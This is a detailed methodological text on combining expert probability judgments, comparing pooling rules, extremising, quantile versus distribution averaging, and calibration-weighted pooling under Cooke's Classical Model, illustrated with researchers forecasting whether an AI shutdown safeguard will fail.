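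The post's main objection to the geometric mean of odds is that the results may not add up to 100%. For example, three experts might consider three outcomes, exactly one of which must happen, and each give 50% to a different outcome and 25% to each of the other two. The geometric mean of odds gives each outcome 32.5%, for a total of 97.5%, while the simple mean gives each a third. The organisers can rescale the figures to reach 100%, but then the answer for one outcome depends on whether they also asked about the others. A study that asks separately about several ways a safeguard could fail would have this problem.

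The mean has a different problem when new evidence arrives after the survey, because the updated figure depends on whether the updating is done before or after averaging. Suppose everyone agrees that a test result is twice as likely if the safeguard will fail as if it will hold, which doubles each researcher's odds of failure. If the researchers update their own answers and the organisers take the mean again, they get 38%. If the organisers instead double the odds of the old mean, they get 48%. The geometric mean of odds is 31% either way, so it is more convenient for an estimate that people will keep updating.

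### Beating the average panellist

There is a well-known argument for the mean: under squared error, it does at least as well as the average member of the panel. The proof takes a few lines. Let x be 1 if the safeguard fails and 0 if it doesn't, let pᵢ be the answer of researcher i, and let m be the mean answer. A researcher's squared error is (pᵢ − x)². The difference pᵢ − x equals (pᵢ − m) + (m − x). Squaring this and averaging over the panel produces a cross term, 2(m − x) times the average of (pᵢ − m), which is zero because deviations from a mean always cancel. What remains is:

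average of (pᵢ − x)² = (m − x)² + average of (pᵢ − m)²

The last term is the variance of the answers, which can't be negative, so the mean's squared error is never larger than the panel's average squared error. It is smaller whenever the answers differ.

In the example, if the safeguard fails, the researchers' average squared error is 0.591 and the squared error of their mean answer is 0.473. If it holds, the figures are 0.215 and 0.097. The difference is 0.117 in both cases because it equals the variance of the researchers' answers, which does not depend on whether the safeguard fails.

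A theorem in *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) extends this to a broad class of scoring rules that reward honest answers. Each rule has a matching pooling method, and the pooled forecast beats the experts' average score by the same amount whichever outcome occurs. For the logarithmic score, the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, the matching method is the geometric mean of odds. The argument therefore favours the mean only for someone who has already chosen to score forecasts by squared error.

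Beating the average panel member is also a low bar. If the safeguard fails, the mean's error is 0.473, nearly twice the 0.25 that someone who knew nothing could get by answering 50%. The researchers who answered 50% and 90% would both beat the mean in that case, and the other three would beat it if the safeguard holds. The mean's advantage over the average member equals the variance of the answers, so it is largest when the panel disagrees most, which is when many members must be badly wrong.

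Satopää and Ungar (2015) prove the stronger negative result that a weighted average of differing forecasts is never the best possible forecast, even if each forecaster uses their own information well. The average doesn't behave like the forecast of someone who had all the forecasters' information.

### Extremising

Averaging ignores whether forecasters are relying on the same evidence. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, imagine a basket holding a fair coin and a two-headed one. Someone draws a coin, and each of two forecasters sees one flip of it land heads. Each correctly puts the chance that it is the two-headed coin at 2/3. If they saw the same flip, the right combined answer is also 2/3. If they saw different flips, it is 4/5, because two heads are stronger evidence than one. Any average of their answers is 2/3 in both cases,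 and we can't tell from the two answers alone which case applies.

Extremising means pushing a pooled probability away from 50% to account for evidence that averaging leaves out. One common method raises the pooled odds to a power greater than 1. With a power of 1.5, the five researchers' pooled odds fall from 0.221 to 0.104, which lowers their pooled probability from 18% to 9%.

*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (2014) gives another justification. Probabilities can't go below 0% or above 100%, so when the right answer is close to either limit, random errors can be larger in the direction of 50% and pull the mean toward 50%. The median doesn't have this problem, and averages of log-odds arguably don't either.

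The case for extremising weakens as forecasters share more information. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2017) show in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* that if experts have similar training or use similar models, the organisers should extremise less and may even need to move the average the other way. Alignment researchers share many sources, and after a Delphi study they have also read one another's reasons, so their answers are closer to repeated reports of the same evidence than to independent evidence.

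Lichtendahl and colleagues also argue that the starting point should be the base rate, or what everyone would have believed before seeing any specific evidence, not 50%. In Phoenix, where it rains on about 10% of days, a 40% forecast of rain is more extreme than a 30% one. Starting from the base rate can reverse the direction of the correction. If safeguards like the one in the example fail 10% of the time, the panel's 18% is already above the base rate, and applying the same power of 1.5 to its distance from the base rate raises it to 24%, instead of lowering it to 9%. Nobody knows the base rate for a safeguard on a kind of system that doesn't exist yet, so the organisers can't tell whether to push the panel's answer up or down.

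Forecasting tournaments provide most of the evidence for extremising. Researchers usually compare methods by the Brier score, the average squared error, so lower is better. Satopää and colleagues used 123 questions about world events, answered by 44 superforecasters in a tournament run for the US intelligence agencies. The mean scored 0.132 and the geometric mean of odds scored 0.128. A method that estimates from the answers how much the forecasters' information overlaps, and extremises accordingly, scored 0.123. Answering every question with the overall frequency of the events would have scored 0.152.

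*Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* found the same order on 899 questions from the public forecasting site Metaculus, with scores of 0.138 for the mean, 0.134 for the median, 0.130 for the geometric mean of odds and 0.126 for an extremised version. Giving more weight to recent forecasts lowered the mean's score from 0.138 to 0.122, twice the improvement from replacing the mean with the geometric mean of odds.

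In *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures* (2021), Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues compared 21 pooling methods on up to three sets of forecasts, two about world events and one about whether published findings would replicate. An extremised mean was among the best, and the plain mean and median were often among the worst. But the gaps were small. Brier scores on the replication questions ranged only from 0.11 to 0.15, and the team considers none of the differences conclusive. They attribute extremising's success to the average forecast being on the correct side of 50% more than 84% of the time. If a panel is often on the wrong side, extremising makes its errors worse.

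The right amount of extremising also varies from crowd to crowd. Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, fitted a one-parameter rule to data from more than 1,300 forecasters. According to Neyman's thesis, squaring the pooled odds worked well on that data. On Metaculus, raising the pooled odds to a power of about 1.5 worked best, but that figure was chosen after the answers were known. Forecasts from teams of superforecasters, who are well informed and share what they know, often needed little or no extremising.

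Neyman and Tim Roughgarden instead derived a figure from theory of about 1.73 for large panels. It gives the best worst-case guarantee, provided that each extra expert adds less new information than the last. Neyman still advises setting the power from past data. Alignment researchers have no such record of resolved questions about highly capable systems, so a study of their views should publish the unextremised average as its main figure.

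### Averaging distributions or quantiles

Combining experts' ranges for a quantity requires a further choice. For example, two experts might forecast the failure rate on a shutdown test, one giving a 90% range of 0% to 1% and the other 10% to 11%.

To average the distributions, the organisers pick a failure rate, say 5%, and average the experts' probabilities that the true rate is below it. The first expert is nearly sure that the true rate is below 5% and the second is nearly sure that it is higher, so the average is about 50%. Repeating this for every rate produces a distribution with two humps, one around each expert's range. Its 90% range runs from just above 0% to just below 11%.

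To average the quantiles, the organisers pick a percentile and average the experts' values for it. If one expert's 90% range is 0% to 1% and the other's is 10% to 11%, the 5th percentiles average to 5% and the 95th percentiles to 6%. The panel's 90% range is then 5% to 6%, which both experts think is almost certainly wrong. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020) give this example in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* and call quantile averaging a common and rather severe mistake.

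The problem, as Cooke (2022) explains in *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence*, is that the width of the averaged range is the average of the experts' widths, however far apart the experts are. If the second expert had said 50% to 51%, the panel's range would have been 25% to 26%, still one point wide. When the organisers average distributions instead, the variance of the result is the average of the experts' variances plus the variance of their means. In the first example, assuming bell-shaped distributions, the experts' own uncertainty contributes about 0.09 to the variance and the distance between them contributes 25, which quantile averaging discards.

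Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, report that quantile averages failed a test of statistical accuracy in 18 of the same 33 studies they used to check individual experts' calibration. A method fails this test if there would be less than a 5% chance of such poor results were its stated ranges accurate, so an accurate method should fail in one or two studies out of 33. In Cooke's later set of 49 studies, which includes those 33, quantile averages failed in 28 and equally weighted averages of distributions failed in two.

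Quantile averaging also gives worse central estimates. In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200. The average of their medians was 533, while the median of their averaged distributions was close to 200. Over 570 such estimates, Cooke and colleagues found that the typical error from averaging medians was 1.46 times the error from averaging distributions and then taking the median. Both methods weight experts equally, so neither is Cooke's own Classical Model.

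Lichtendahl and colleagues (2013) make the case for quantile averaging in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* They show that averaging quantiles gives the same mean as averaging probabilities, but always a lower variance. They argue that this narrower distribution can be a better forecast even when the probability average is already overconfident, and support the argument with professional economists' forecasts of growth and inflation. McAndrew and colleagues also cite a proof that averaging well-calibrated distributions produces one that is too wide, which is a theoretical reason to want a narrower result.

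Differences in the quality of individual experts' ranges probably explain much of the conflict. If every expert is well calibrated, averaging distributions makes the combined range wider than it needs to be. But only 140 of the 530 experts in Cooke's 49 studies individually passed the 5% test. When most experts' ranges are too narrow or in the wrong place, the extra width makes up for some of their errors, and quantile averaging removes it. Economists who repeatedly forecast the same few quantities get far more feedback than alignment researchers do, so a shutdown study should average distributions unless its own calibration questions show that the panel's ranges are sound.

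Quantile averaging is still attractive because it needs only the numbers the experts gave, with no fitted curves. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which combined epidemic forecasts from many teams, adopted it. A possible compromise is to take the median of the experts' probabilities at each value instead of the mean. *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* shows that the median is better calibrated than the mean if the experts are independent and well calibrated, but a panel of alignment researchers is unlikely to meet those conditions.

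### One person, one vote

Equal weighting needs no track record, which is a large advantage in a field where few of the important forecasts have come due. The organisers can't favour one camp by choosing test questions that its members find easy, because there are no test questions. A minister or a journalist can understand the method in one sentence and check the arithmetic. Williams and colleagues add that any other weights are themselves uncertain, and McAndrew and colleagues conclude from earlier research that more advanced methods improve only marginally on equal weights. (A later section compares equal weighting with calibration weighting in detail.)

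The weakness is that equal weighting rewards whichever school of thought has more people on the panel. Three of the five researchers in the example think the safeguard will probably hold, and two think it may well fail. This is what happens to each average if the organisers add two more people from one side or the other:

| Average | Original five | Two more at 5% | Two more at 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
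| Mean | 31% | 24% | 42% |
| Median | 10% | 5% | 50% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 18% | 13% | 30% |

The mean can come out at 24% or 42% even though nobody has changed their mind and no new evidence has arrived. The median, which people often recommend for its robustness, moves the most, from 5% to 50%. A few extreme answers have little effect on it, but on a divided panel it falls on whichever side has the majority.

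The organisers could average within each school first and then across the schools. The three researchers who trust the safeguard average 5.3% and the other two average 70%, so the result would be about 38%. Adding more people with typical views to either school would barely change it. But somebody would have to decide how many schools there are and who belongs to each, and a position held by two people would count as much as one held by two hundred.

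## Weighting experts by their calibration scores

Calibration-weighted pooling gives the most influence to the experts who did best on the calibration questions, even if few people share their views. Organisers who use Cooke's Classical Model (1991) ask experts for ranges, score them and turn the scores into weights. One or two experts often end up with nearly all the influence.

### From ranges to a calibration score

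Each expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for every calibration question, such as a particular model's failure rate on a shutdown test. These three numbers divide the possible answers into four bins. If the expert is well calibrated, about 5% of the true values will fall below the 5th percentile, 45% between the 5th and 50th, 45% between the 50th and 95th, and 5% above the 95th.

Once the organisers know the true values, they count how many fell in each bin. Suppose two experts each answer ten questions. Expert A's true values fall 1, 4, 4, 1 across the bins, and Expert B's fall 3, 2, 2, 3. A perfect match would be 0.5, 4.5, 4.5, 0.5, so A is as close as possible with ten questions. B's 90% ranges missed the true value six times, when they should have missed about once.

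To measure the mismatch, the organisers calculate the relative information between the observed shares, s₁ to s₄, and the expected shares, p₁ to p₄ (0.05, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.05):

I(s, p) = s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and an empty bin adds nothing to the total. If the shares match exactly, the total is 0, because every ratio is 1 and ln 1 is 0. The total grows as the shares move apart. It is 0.044 for A and 0.751 for B.

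Even a well-calibrated expert will have some mismatch by chance. If such an expert answered many sets of ten unrelated questions, the p-value would be the share of sets with a mismatch at least as large as the one observed. Cooke uses this p-value as the calibration score, which runs from 0 to 1, with higher scores being better.

Organisers don't have to simulate this. They multiply I(s, p) by twice the number of questions, N, and look up the result in a standard statistical table, for the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom:

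calibration score = probability that a chi-squared variable is at least 2 × N × I(s, p)

For A, 2 × 10 × 0.044 is about 0.89, which gives a score of 0.83. For B, the result is 15.0 and the score is 0.0018, which means a well-calibrated expert would do as badly as B only about once in 550 sets.

The table is only approximate when there are few questions. Nobody can have a smaller mismatch than A on ten questions, so A's exact p-value would be 1, not 0.83. *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) shows that the approximation is poor for ten questions and good for a hundred, which is more than a study could realistically ask.

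The score falls quickly as the misses add up:

| True values in each bin | Misses outside the 90% range | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, 4, 1 | 2 | 0.83 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 3 | 0.31 |
| 2, 3, 3, 2 | 4 | 0.10 |
| 3, 3, 2, 2 | 5 | 0.014 |
| 3, 2, 2, 3 | 6 | 0.0018 |

An expert can score badly without being overconfident. One whose ranges contain all ten true values, but whose medians are always too low, scores about 0.001.

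### Informativeness and the cut-off

An expert could be well calibrated by giving ranges so wide that they are useless, so the Classical Model has a second score for informativeness. For each question, the organisers set a background range that covers every expert's percentiles and the true value, usually with an extra 10% at each end. For a percentage they can simply use 0 to 100. They then work out what share of the background range each of the expert's four bins takes up, r₁ to r₄, and calculate:

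informativeness = p₁ ln(p₁/r₁) + p₂ ln(p₂/r₂) + p₃ ln(p₃/r₃) + p₄ ln(p₄/r₄)

The expert's score is the average over all the questions. Someone who spreads probability evenly over the whole range gets 0. On a scale from 0 to 100, 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles of 30, 50 and 70 score 0.55, and percentiles of 40, 50 and 60 score about 1.1. The score doesn't depend only on the distance between the outer percentiles, though. Hanea and Nane point out that 15, 17 and 75 scores about the same as 40, 50 and 60, because it puts 45% of the probability between 15 and 17.

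An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if the calibration score is below a cut-off, α:

weight = calibration score × informativeness, if the calibration score is at least α

The organisers divide each weight by the total so that the weights add up to 1, then use them to average the experts' distributions. In a variant called item weighting, they use each expert's informativeness on the question at hand instead of their average informativeness across questions, so experts who give a wide range on an unfamiliar question get less weight on that question.

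If A and B are equally informative, A gets about 460 times B's weight. Even a large difference in informativeness would leave A with far more weight. Hanea and Nane found informativeness scores from 0.25 to 3.81 among 322 experts in older studies. If B had the highest of these scores and A the lowest, A would still get 30 times B's weight.

In *Evaluation of a Performance-Based Expert Elicitation*, Aspinall, Cooke and colleagues (2016) say that the weighting is designed to depend mainly on calibration. They analysed a World Health Organization study in which 72 experts estimated how people catch foodborne diseases. Experts with more concentrated distributions tended to be less accurate (a rank correlation of −0.40), so rewarding confidence alone would have favoured the less accurate experts.

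The organisers choose the cut-off by trying each expert's calibration score in turn. The lowest score keeps everyone, the next lowest drops the worst-calibrated expert, and the highest leaves only the best-calibrated one. For each cut-off, they pool the remaining experts' distributions and score the result on the calibration questions as if it came from another expert. They keep the cut-off whose pooled answer has the highest product of calibration and informativeness.

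This rule was a late addition. Cooke (2008), in *Response to discussants*, recalls that the theory required a cut-off but did not specify its value, and that Simon French suggested choosing it this way. Willy Aspinall, who has run many of these studies, prefers a cut-off low enough to give every expert some weight. Cooke thinks this is not really consistent with the theory but says it has worked well in practice.

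The search doesn't always find the best answer. In a defence study with 13 calibration questions, three experts tied for the highest possible score, 0.928. Hanea and Nane found that pooling all three gave a worse result than leaving one of them out.

### Why a few people get most of the weight

In *Palliative Non-Operative Management in Geriatric Hip Fracture Patients*, Bui, Groothuis-Oudshoorn and colleagues (2024) asked Dutch surgeons and surgical residents to estimate the risk that each of 16 hypothetical patients would die within 30 days of a hip operation. Nine participants also answered 14 calibration questions about death rates among real patients. Two residents scored 0.53 and 0.32, while nobody else scored above 0.05. Those two residents together received 93% of the weight.

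Weight usually concentrates on one or a few experts when most of the panel is poorly calibrated. In the WHO study, only four of the 72 experts scored above 0.05. If most experts score 0.001 or less, anyone who scores 0.3 gets nearly all the weight, even without a cut-off. Choosing the cut-off to maximise the pooled score then often removes everyone else.

*Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) simulated panels of eight experts. The pooled answer relied on the equivalent of fewer than 1.5 equally weighted experts with the cut-off that scored best, and roughly three to five with no cut-off.

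Even the best-calibrated expert on a panel may not be well calibrated. Calleo reanalysed a study of oil markets and economic growth in which one of six experts received all the weight despite a calibration score of 0.011. In a study of political violence, all 15 experts scored below 0.001, and one of them still received 98% of the weight. Organisers should decide in advance what to do if everyone scores very low. Hanea and Nane think equal weights are the better choice in that case.

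Concentrating weight on a few experts is reasonable if the only aim is an accurate forecast and skill on the calibration questions carries over to the target question. But a panel weighted this way no longer represents its field. Suppose A thinks there is a 15% chance that a shutdown safeguard will fail, and B thinks the chance is 60%. Equal weighting gives 37.5%, while weighting them 460 to 1 in A's favour gives 15.1%, and a reader who sees only the second figure can't tell that B disagrees. Even if an organiser recruits 30 alignment researchers from every school of thought, the published result may in effect be the opinion of two of them.

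Cooke and others reply that an expert with zero weight is still useful. Everyone's percentiles help set the background ranges, and the weighted experts may already cover what the others know. Hanea and Nane describe a study of ice sheets in which removing an expert with zero weight lowered the pooled calibration score from 0.7 to 0.3. That is a good reason to keep such experts on the panel, but their opinions are still left out of the published number. A shutdown study that uses these weights should publish the equally weighted result beside the weighted one, and say how many people account for most of the weight.

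The hip-fracture study also shows how much can depend on whether skill on the calibration questions carries over to the questions of interest. Calibration weighting gave a lower risk than equal weighting for every patient, and for the sickest it gave 51% rather than 63%. Bui and colleagues suspected that even 63% was too low. The true answers to their calibration questions ranged only from 3.9% to 33.2%, so the two residents had shown only that they could judge the risk for fairly healthy patients.

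### Using a p-value as a weight

Statisticians normally use a p-value to decide whether to reject a hypothesis, which here is that the expert is well calibrated. They don't treat a p-value of 0.8 as twice as good as one of 0.4. Hanea and Nane describe two experts whose answers to ten questions differ only in four medians. One expert's four medians are exactly right, but a true value equal to the median counts in the bin below it. This expert's tally across the four bins is therefore 1, 6, 2, 1, which gives a score of 0.39. The other expert's tally is 1, 4, 4, 1, which gives 0.83.

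Hanea and Nane say that both experts are well calibrated and that the difference between their calibration scores means little. Yet if the experts are equally informative, the formula gives twice as much weight to the one with the worse medians.

Defenders of the method reply that the p-value is used to measure how well an expert's probabilities agree with the data, not to test the expert (Nane and Cooke, 2024, *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*). They accept that the approximation can detect only large differences between experts, but say that such differences are usually present. This is a good defence of the gap between A and B, but it doesn't justify giving one good expert twice the weight of another.

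A p-value also depends on both how miscalibrated someone is and how much evidence there is of it. If A and B had answered 20 questions and their true values had fallen in the same proportions, A's advantage would have grown from 460 to more than 450,000, although neither would be better or worse calibrated. More questions help identify the best experts, but they also concentrate the weights further. Software for the Classical Model has a setting called calibration power, which scores experts as if they had answered fewer questions. Hanea and Nane advise using it only to compare studies of different sizes.

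### Whether honesty pays

Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, asks whether the weights give experts a reason to report their beliefs honestly on each question. Cooke (2016), in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*, proves that honesty gives the highest expected score in the long run if the questions are independent. The method has a cut-off because the proof requires one. But ten questions are too few to count as a long run, and the proof applies to the expert's probabilities averaged over all the questions, so an expert could still cheat on individual ones.

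For example, suppose an expert knows only that ten failure rates all lie between 3% and 97%. On four questions the expert gives 1%, 98% and 99% as the percentiles, so the true value must fall in the second bin. On another four the expert gives 1%, 2% and 99%, which puts it in the third. On the ninth question the expert gives 97%, 98% and 99%, which puts the true value in the lowest bin, and on the tenth 1%, 2% and 3%, which puts it in the highest. The four bins then hold 1, 4, 4 and 1 true values, which gives a calibration score of 0.83, the best possible. The informativeness score is 1.9, higher than that of at least half of the 322 experts.

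Any organiser would reject these answers, but would find it hard to spot a milder version in which an expert deliberately misses one question to balance the tally. Reading the experts' written reasons is probably the best protection.

In his 2008 reply to Clemen, Cooke argues that rewarding each answer and producing an accurate combined distribution are different goals, and that the usual scoring rules serve the second badly. For example, two forecasters each give a probability of rain, from 5% to 95%, for each of 1,000 days. The first forecaster's probabilities all match how often it rains: when the forecast is 35%, it rains 35% of the time. With the second forecaster, it never rains when the forecast is below 50% and always rains when it is above 50%. The second forecaster is very badly calibrated but gets the better Brier score, 0.08 against 0.17.

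Cooke sees this as a fault in the Brier score. But anyone deciding whether to take an umbrella should listen to the second forecaster, who is always on the right side of 50%. A better-calibrated forecaster can therefore be less useful, which is a problem for a method that bases most of an expert's weight on calibration.

### How much depends on the questions

With ten calibration questions, the pooled answer's calibration score depends heavily on each one. Cooke reports that removing a single question often changes the score by a factor of two or three.

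Nane and Cooke looked at where the true values fell within the distributions that 20 experts gave for 16 questions about ice sheets. Differences between the questions explained 55% of the variation and differences between the experts less than 2%, so some answers surprised nearly everyone. The second figure understates how much the experts differed in calibration, because it compares their averages. If the true values fall far below an expert's estimates half the time and far above them the other half, that expert has the same average as one who is always close. Still, a different set of questions could give different experts the best calibration scores.

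The older advice was to ask eight to ten questions. Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15, on varied subjects and in exactly the same format as the target questions. The last condition is awkward for a shutdown study. The Classical Model as normally used scores ranges for quantities, such as a failure rate, while the conditional question about AGI asks for a single probability. Cooke also proposed a version for such probabilities, but few studies have used it and it needs many more calibration questions. Organisers who apply weights earned on ranges to single probabilities are assuming that one skill carries over to the other. (A later section considers what calibration questions alignment research can supply.)

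### Questions that share a cause

The chi-squared table assumes that the questions are independent, so that missing one doesn't change the expert's chance of missing the next. Suppose instead that all ten questions are about one developer's new model, each on a different set of tasks, and that the developer has found a training method that makes the model stop nearly every time. All ten failure rates could then fall below every expert's 5th percentile. A well-calibrated expert will sometimes be surprised like this, but the formula counts the one surprise as ten separate mistakes.

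Cooke describes independence as something the decision-maker wants from experts, not an assumption about them. A decision-maker doesn't want an expert who would have to widen the later ranges after seeing the first few answers. This is a fair point about experts who learn during the study, but Calleo shows that even an ideal expert, who knows exactly how the quantities are related and gives a perfect range for each, will tend to miss related questions together. These joint misses come from how the questions are related, so honest separate ranges can't prevent them.

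In Calleo's simulations, 5% of perfectly calibrated experts should have scored below 0.05. When the questions were strongly related, 14% did with ten questions and 68% did with a hundred. Adding questions from the same source makes these misleadingly low scores more common because the apparent evidence grows much faster than the real evidence. If every pair of questions has a correlation of at least 0.25, the whole set can't provide more evidence than about 15 independent questions, however many it contains.

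Calleo's correction, published in October 2026, scores experts on the number of independent questions that would carry the same information. It starts from the design effect, δ, which measures how much more the tallies vary than they would if the questions were unrelated. The effective number of questions is N/δ, and in the simplest version the organisers use it in place of N:

corrected score = probability that a chi-squared variable is at least 2 × (N/δ) × I(s, p)

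This is the software's existing calibration power setting, but with a reason for choosing its value. If A's and B's ten questions counted as only five, B's score would rise from 0.0018 to 0.057 and A's from 0.83 to 0.93. The ratio of A's score to B's would fall from 460 to 16.

To estimate δ, Calleo labels each question by what it measures, where and when. For each expert, the method then checks whether the true values for questions that share more labels fall at similar points in the expert's distributions. It uses only the order of these points, so estimates that are always too high or ranges that are always too narrow still count against an expert.

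In the study of political violence, 21 questions carried about as much information as 11 independent ones. In a study of terrorism and conflict, 18 were equivalent to 13, and in the study of oil and growth, 20 were equivalent to 11. These figures are rough, because other reasonable ways of modelling the overlap gave between 8 and 15. Even so, correcting for the overlap reduced the leading expert's share of the weight from 98% to 85% in the study of political violence and from 100% to 84% in the study of oil and growth.

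Conclusions about individual experts are less certain. The correction raised one terrorism panelist's score from 0.015 to 0.079, which is above the usual threshold, but under other assumptions the corrected score ranged from 0.017 to 0.145. The correction also did not improve the pooled forecasts in Calleo's simulations, and sometimes made them slightly worse. The uncorrected score penalized everyone too much, but it most heavily penalized the experts who really were badly calibrated.

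Every formula is also limited by the fact that all the experts are scored against the same true values. If shutdown failure rates are lower than the whole panel expected, the researchers may share a bias towards pessimism, or one unforeseen advance may have affected every result. A single round of questions can't separate these explanations. Older results of the same kind would help, because they show how closely such failure rates usually move together. Organisers can also draw their questions from different developers, kinds of test and dates, and record these details for each question so that somebody can later estimate how much the questions overlap.

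## Testing whether calibration weights beat equal weights

Hemming and colleagues count 76 of 78 studies in which calibration weights beat equal weights on the questions that organisers used to set them. This is weak evidence for calibration weights, because the organisers already knew the answers when they chose the weights.

Suppose twelve people each guess the results of ten coin tosses. There is a 90% chance that the best of them gets at least seven right, and anyone who gave that person all the weight would seem to have found an expert. But on the next ten tosses, that person will get five right on average. Luck can raise the Classical Model's score on the calibration questions in the same way, because its cut-off is the one that maximizes that score.

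An out-of-sample test scores the weights on questions that weren't used to set them. Ideally these would be the target questions, but their answers are rarely known in time, so researchers usually split the calibration questions instead. With ten questions, they might set the weights on eight (the training set), compare calibration weights with equal weights on the other two (the test set), and repeat this for all 45 ways of choosing the two. It is hard to detect a difference between the methods with a small test set, but enlarging it leaves fewer questions for setting the weights, which makes them less reliable.

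### The dispute from 2008 to 2020

Clemen removed one question at a time, recalculated the weights from the rest and used them to predict the missing answer. Calibration weights beat equal weights in 9 of 14 studies. If the two methods were equally good, calibration weights would still win in at least nine studies about 21% of the time. The 14 studies were also not a random sample.

Cooke (2008) called this the most important issue Clemen had raised. According to Colson and Cooke, Cooke tested it on the 13 studies with at least 16 questions, splitting each study's questions in half and using each half to predict the other. Calibration weights beat equal weights in 20 of the 26 comparisons. But the two comparisons from each study share the same experts, so they give less evidence than 26 separate studies would.

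Lin and Cheng then applied Clemen's procedure to more studies. They found a significant advantage for calibration weights with 28 studies, but no significant difference with 40. Colson and Cooke object that Lin and Cheng did not report checking their code against the standard software, and that some of their figures differ greatly from those already published.

Removing one question at a time can also make the weights look worse than they are. Say one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of landing heads and another gives it 20%. After five heads and five tails they have done equally well, so each gets half the weight and the pooled probability of heads is 50%. If the researchers remove one of the tails, the first expert gets four times the second's weight, and the pooled probability of tails, the result the weights now have to predict, falls to 32%. Removing a head lowers the pooled probability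 of heads in the same way. The removed toss therefore always goes against the weights, whereas a new toss would do so only half the time.

This example shows that Clemen's tests and Lin and Cheng's were somewhat unfair to calibration weights. It doesn't show how much the bias affected their results, because it uses a simpler weighting rule than the Classical Model.

Eggstaff, Mazzuchi and Sarkani (2014) tried every possible split of the questions. There are 1,022 ways to split ten questions and 131,070 ways to split 17, and trying all of the latter takes a fast computer more than a day. Calibration weights had the higher combined score (calibration multiplied by informativeness) in 45 of 62 studies. Some of the 62 were pieces of larger studies and shared the same experts. Without those pieces and the studies that Colson and Cooke later analysed, calibration weights scored higher in 31 of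 40, which would happen by chance about once in 3,000 times.

Colson and Cooke ran a corrected version of the same code on 33 newer studies. They based their main test on training sets containing 80% of the questions, because smaller ones made the weights too unstable. Calibration weights beat equal weights in 26 studies, which would happen by chance about one time in a thousand. They did better in only 19 or 20 studies when the training sets contained 20% to 40% of the questions, but in at least 22 when the sets contained half or more.

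The combined score for calibration weights was typically 3.36 times the score for equal weights on the original questions, but only 1.44 times on held-out questions. In the "San Diego" study of eight experts, calibration weights scored 1.7 times as high as equal weights on the original questions and less than half as high on held-out ones. Organisers who find this pattern in their own data have good reason to use equal weights, as Colson and Cooke suggest.

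By 2020, Cooke and colleagues had 49 studies. Calibration weights beat equal weights in 42 of them, typically with 1.63 times the combined score. Chance alone would produce that many wins less than once in five million times. However, a higher combined score is not necessarily what a decision-maker wants.

### What a higher combined score means

On held-out questions in the 49 studies, the average calibration score was 0.54 for equal weights and 0.43 for calibration weights. A perfectly calibrated source would average about 0.5, or 0.56 when there are only two test questions. So weighting experts by their calibration produced slightly worse-calibrated answers than weighting them equally.

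Calibration weights had a higher combined score because they produced narrower distributions. In the 2017 analysis, these distributions were about twice as informative as those from equal weights once the training set contained at least half of the questions. Doubling the informativeness score roughly halves the width of a 90% range. The calibration score was about 80% of the score for equal weights (0.43 versus 0.54). Multiplying the two ratios gives a combined score about 1.6 times as high, close to what Cooke and colleagues found.

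Colson and Cooke consider such a loss of calibration small, because the scores of experts on the same panel typically differ by a factor of thousands. That is reasonable, but these tests have little power to detect even a moderate loss. With two test questions, pooled answers whose 90% ranges miss one of the two true values still score 0.19, well above the usual failing mark of 0.05.

Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how much a surprise would cost. Suppose a laboratory can spend $5 million preparing for a shutdown failure rate above 6%, and would lose $50 million if such a rate occurred and it hadn't prepared. Preparing is worthwhile if the chance of such a rate is above 10%. If the calibration-weighted distribution gives a 5% chance and the equally weighted one gives 20%, the two methods lead to opposite decisions. A cautious laboratory would use the equally weighted distribution,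 because not preparing is the wrong decision if the true chance is more than double the calibration-weighted estimate of 5%. A funder comparing two experiments might prefer the narrower, calibration-weighted distributions, because two ranges of 0% to 60% would be little help in choosing between the experiments.

### Single best estimates

Cooke and colleagues also checked which method's median came closest to the truth. Averaging the experts' medians gave a typical error 1.46 times that from equally weighted distributions and 1.65 times that from calibration-weighted ones. The team calls these improvements of 46% and 65%, but the reductions in error are 32% and 39%.

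Most of the improvement therefore comes from asking experts for distributions and averaging those, which needs no calibration questions. Adding calibration weights reduces the remaining error by about 12%. That figure may overstate the benefit, because the weights were tested on the same questions used to set them.

Eggstaff and colleagues have better evidence on this point. In 74% of their 75 million held-out predictions, the calibration-weighted median was closer to the truth than the equally weighted one. The predictions overlap heavily, so they provide far less evidence than 75 million independent predictions would. The Classical Model doesn't directly reward medians for being close to the truth, so the medians' accuracy is a side benefit.

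### The scrambling test

Calibration weights can only help if some experts are consistently better than others. But an expert might score badly because of tiredness, distraction or an unlucky set of questions. To test for consistent differences, Cooke and colleagues randomly reassigned the panel's answers to each question among its members, so "expert 1" might have one person's answer to question one and someone else's answer to question two. If the differences between experts were only luck, the scrambled panels should look much like the real one.

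In the earlier example, the true values fell 1, 4, 4, 1 across the four bins for Expert A and 3, 2, 2, 3 for Expert B, and the two experts' calibration scores averaged about 0.42. Scrambling tends to spread the misses more evenly between experts, so each might end up with 2, 3, 3, 2, which scores only 0.10. If a real panel's average score is well above those of its scrambled versions, its misses are therefore probably concentrated in particular people.

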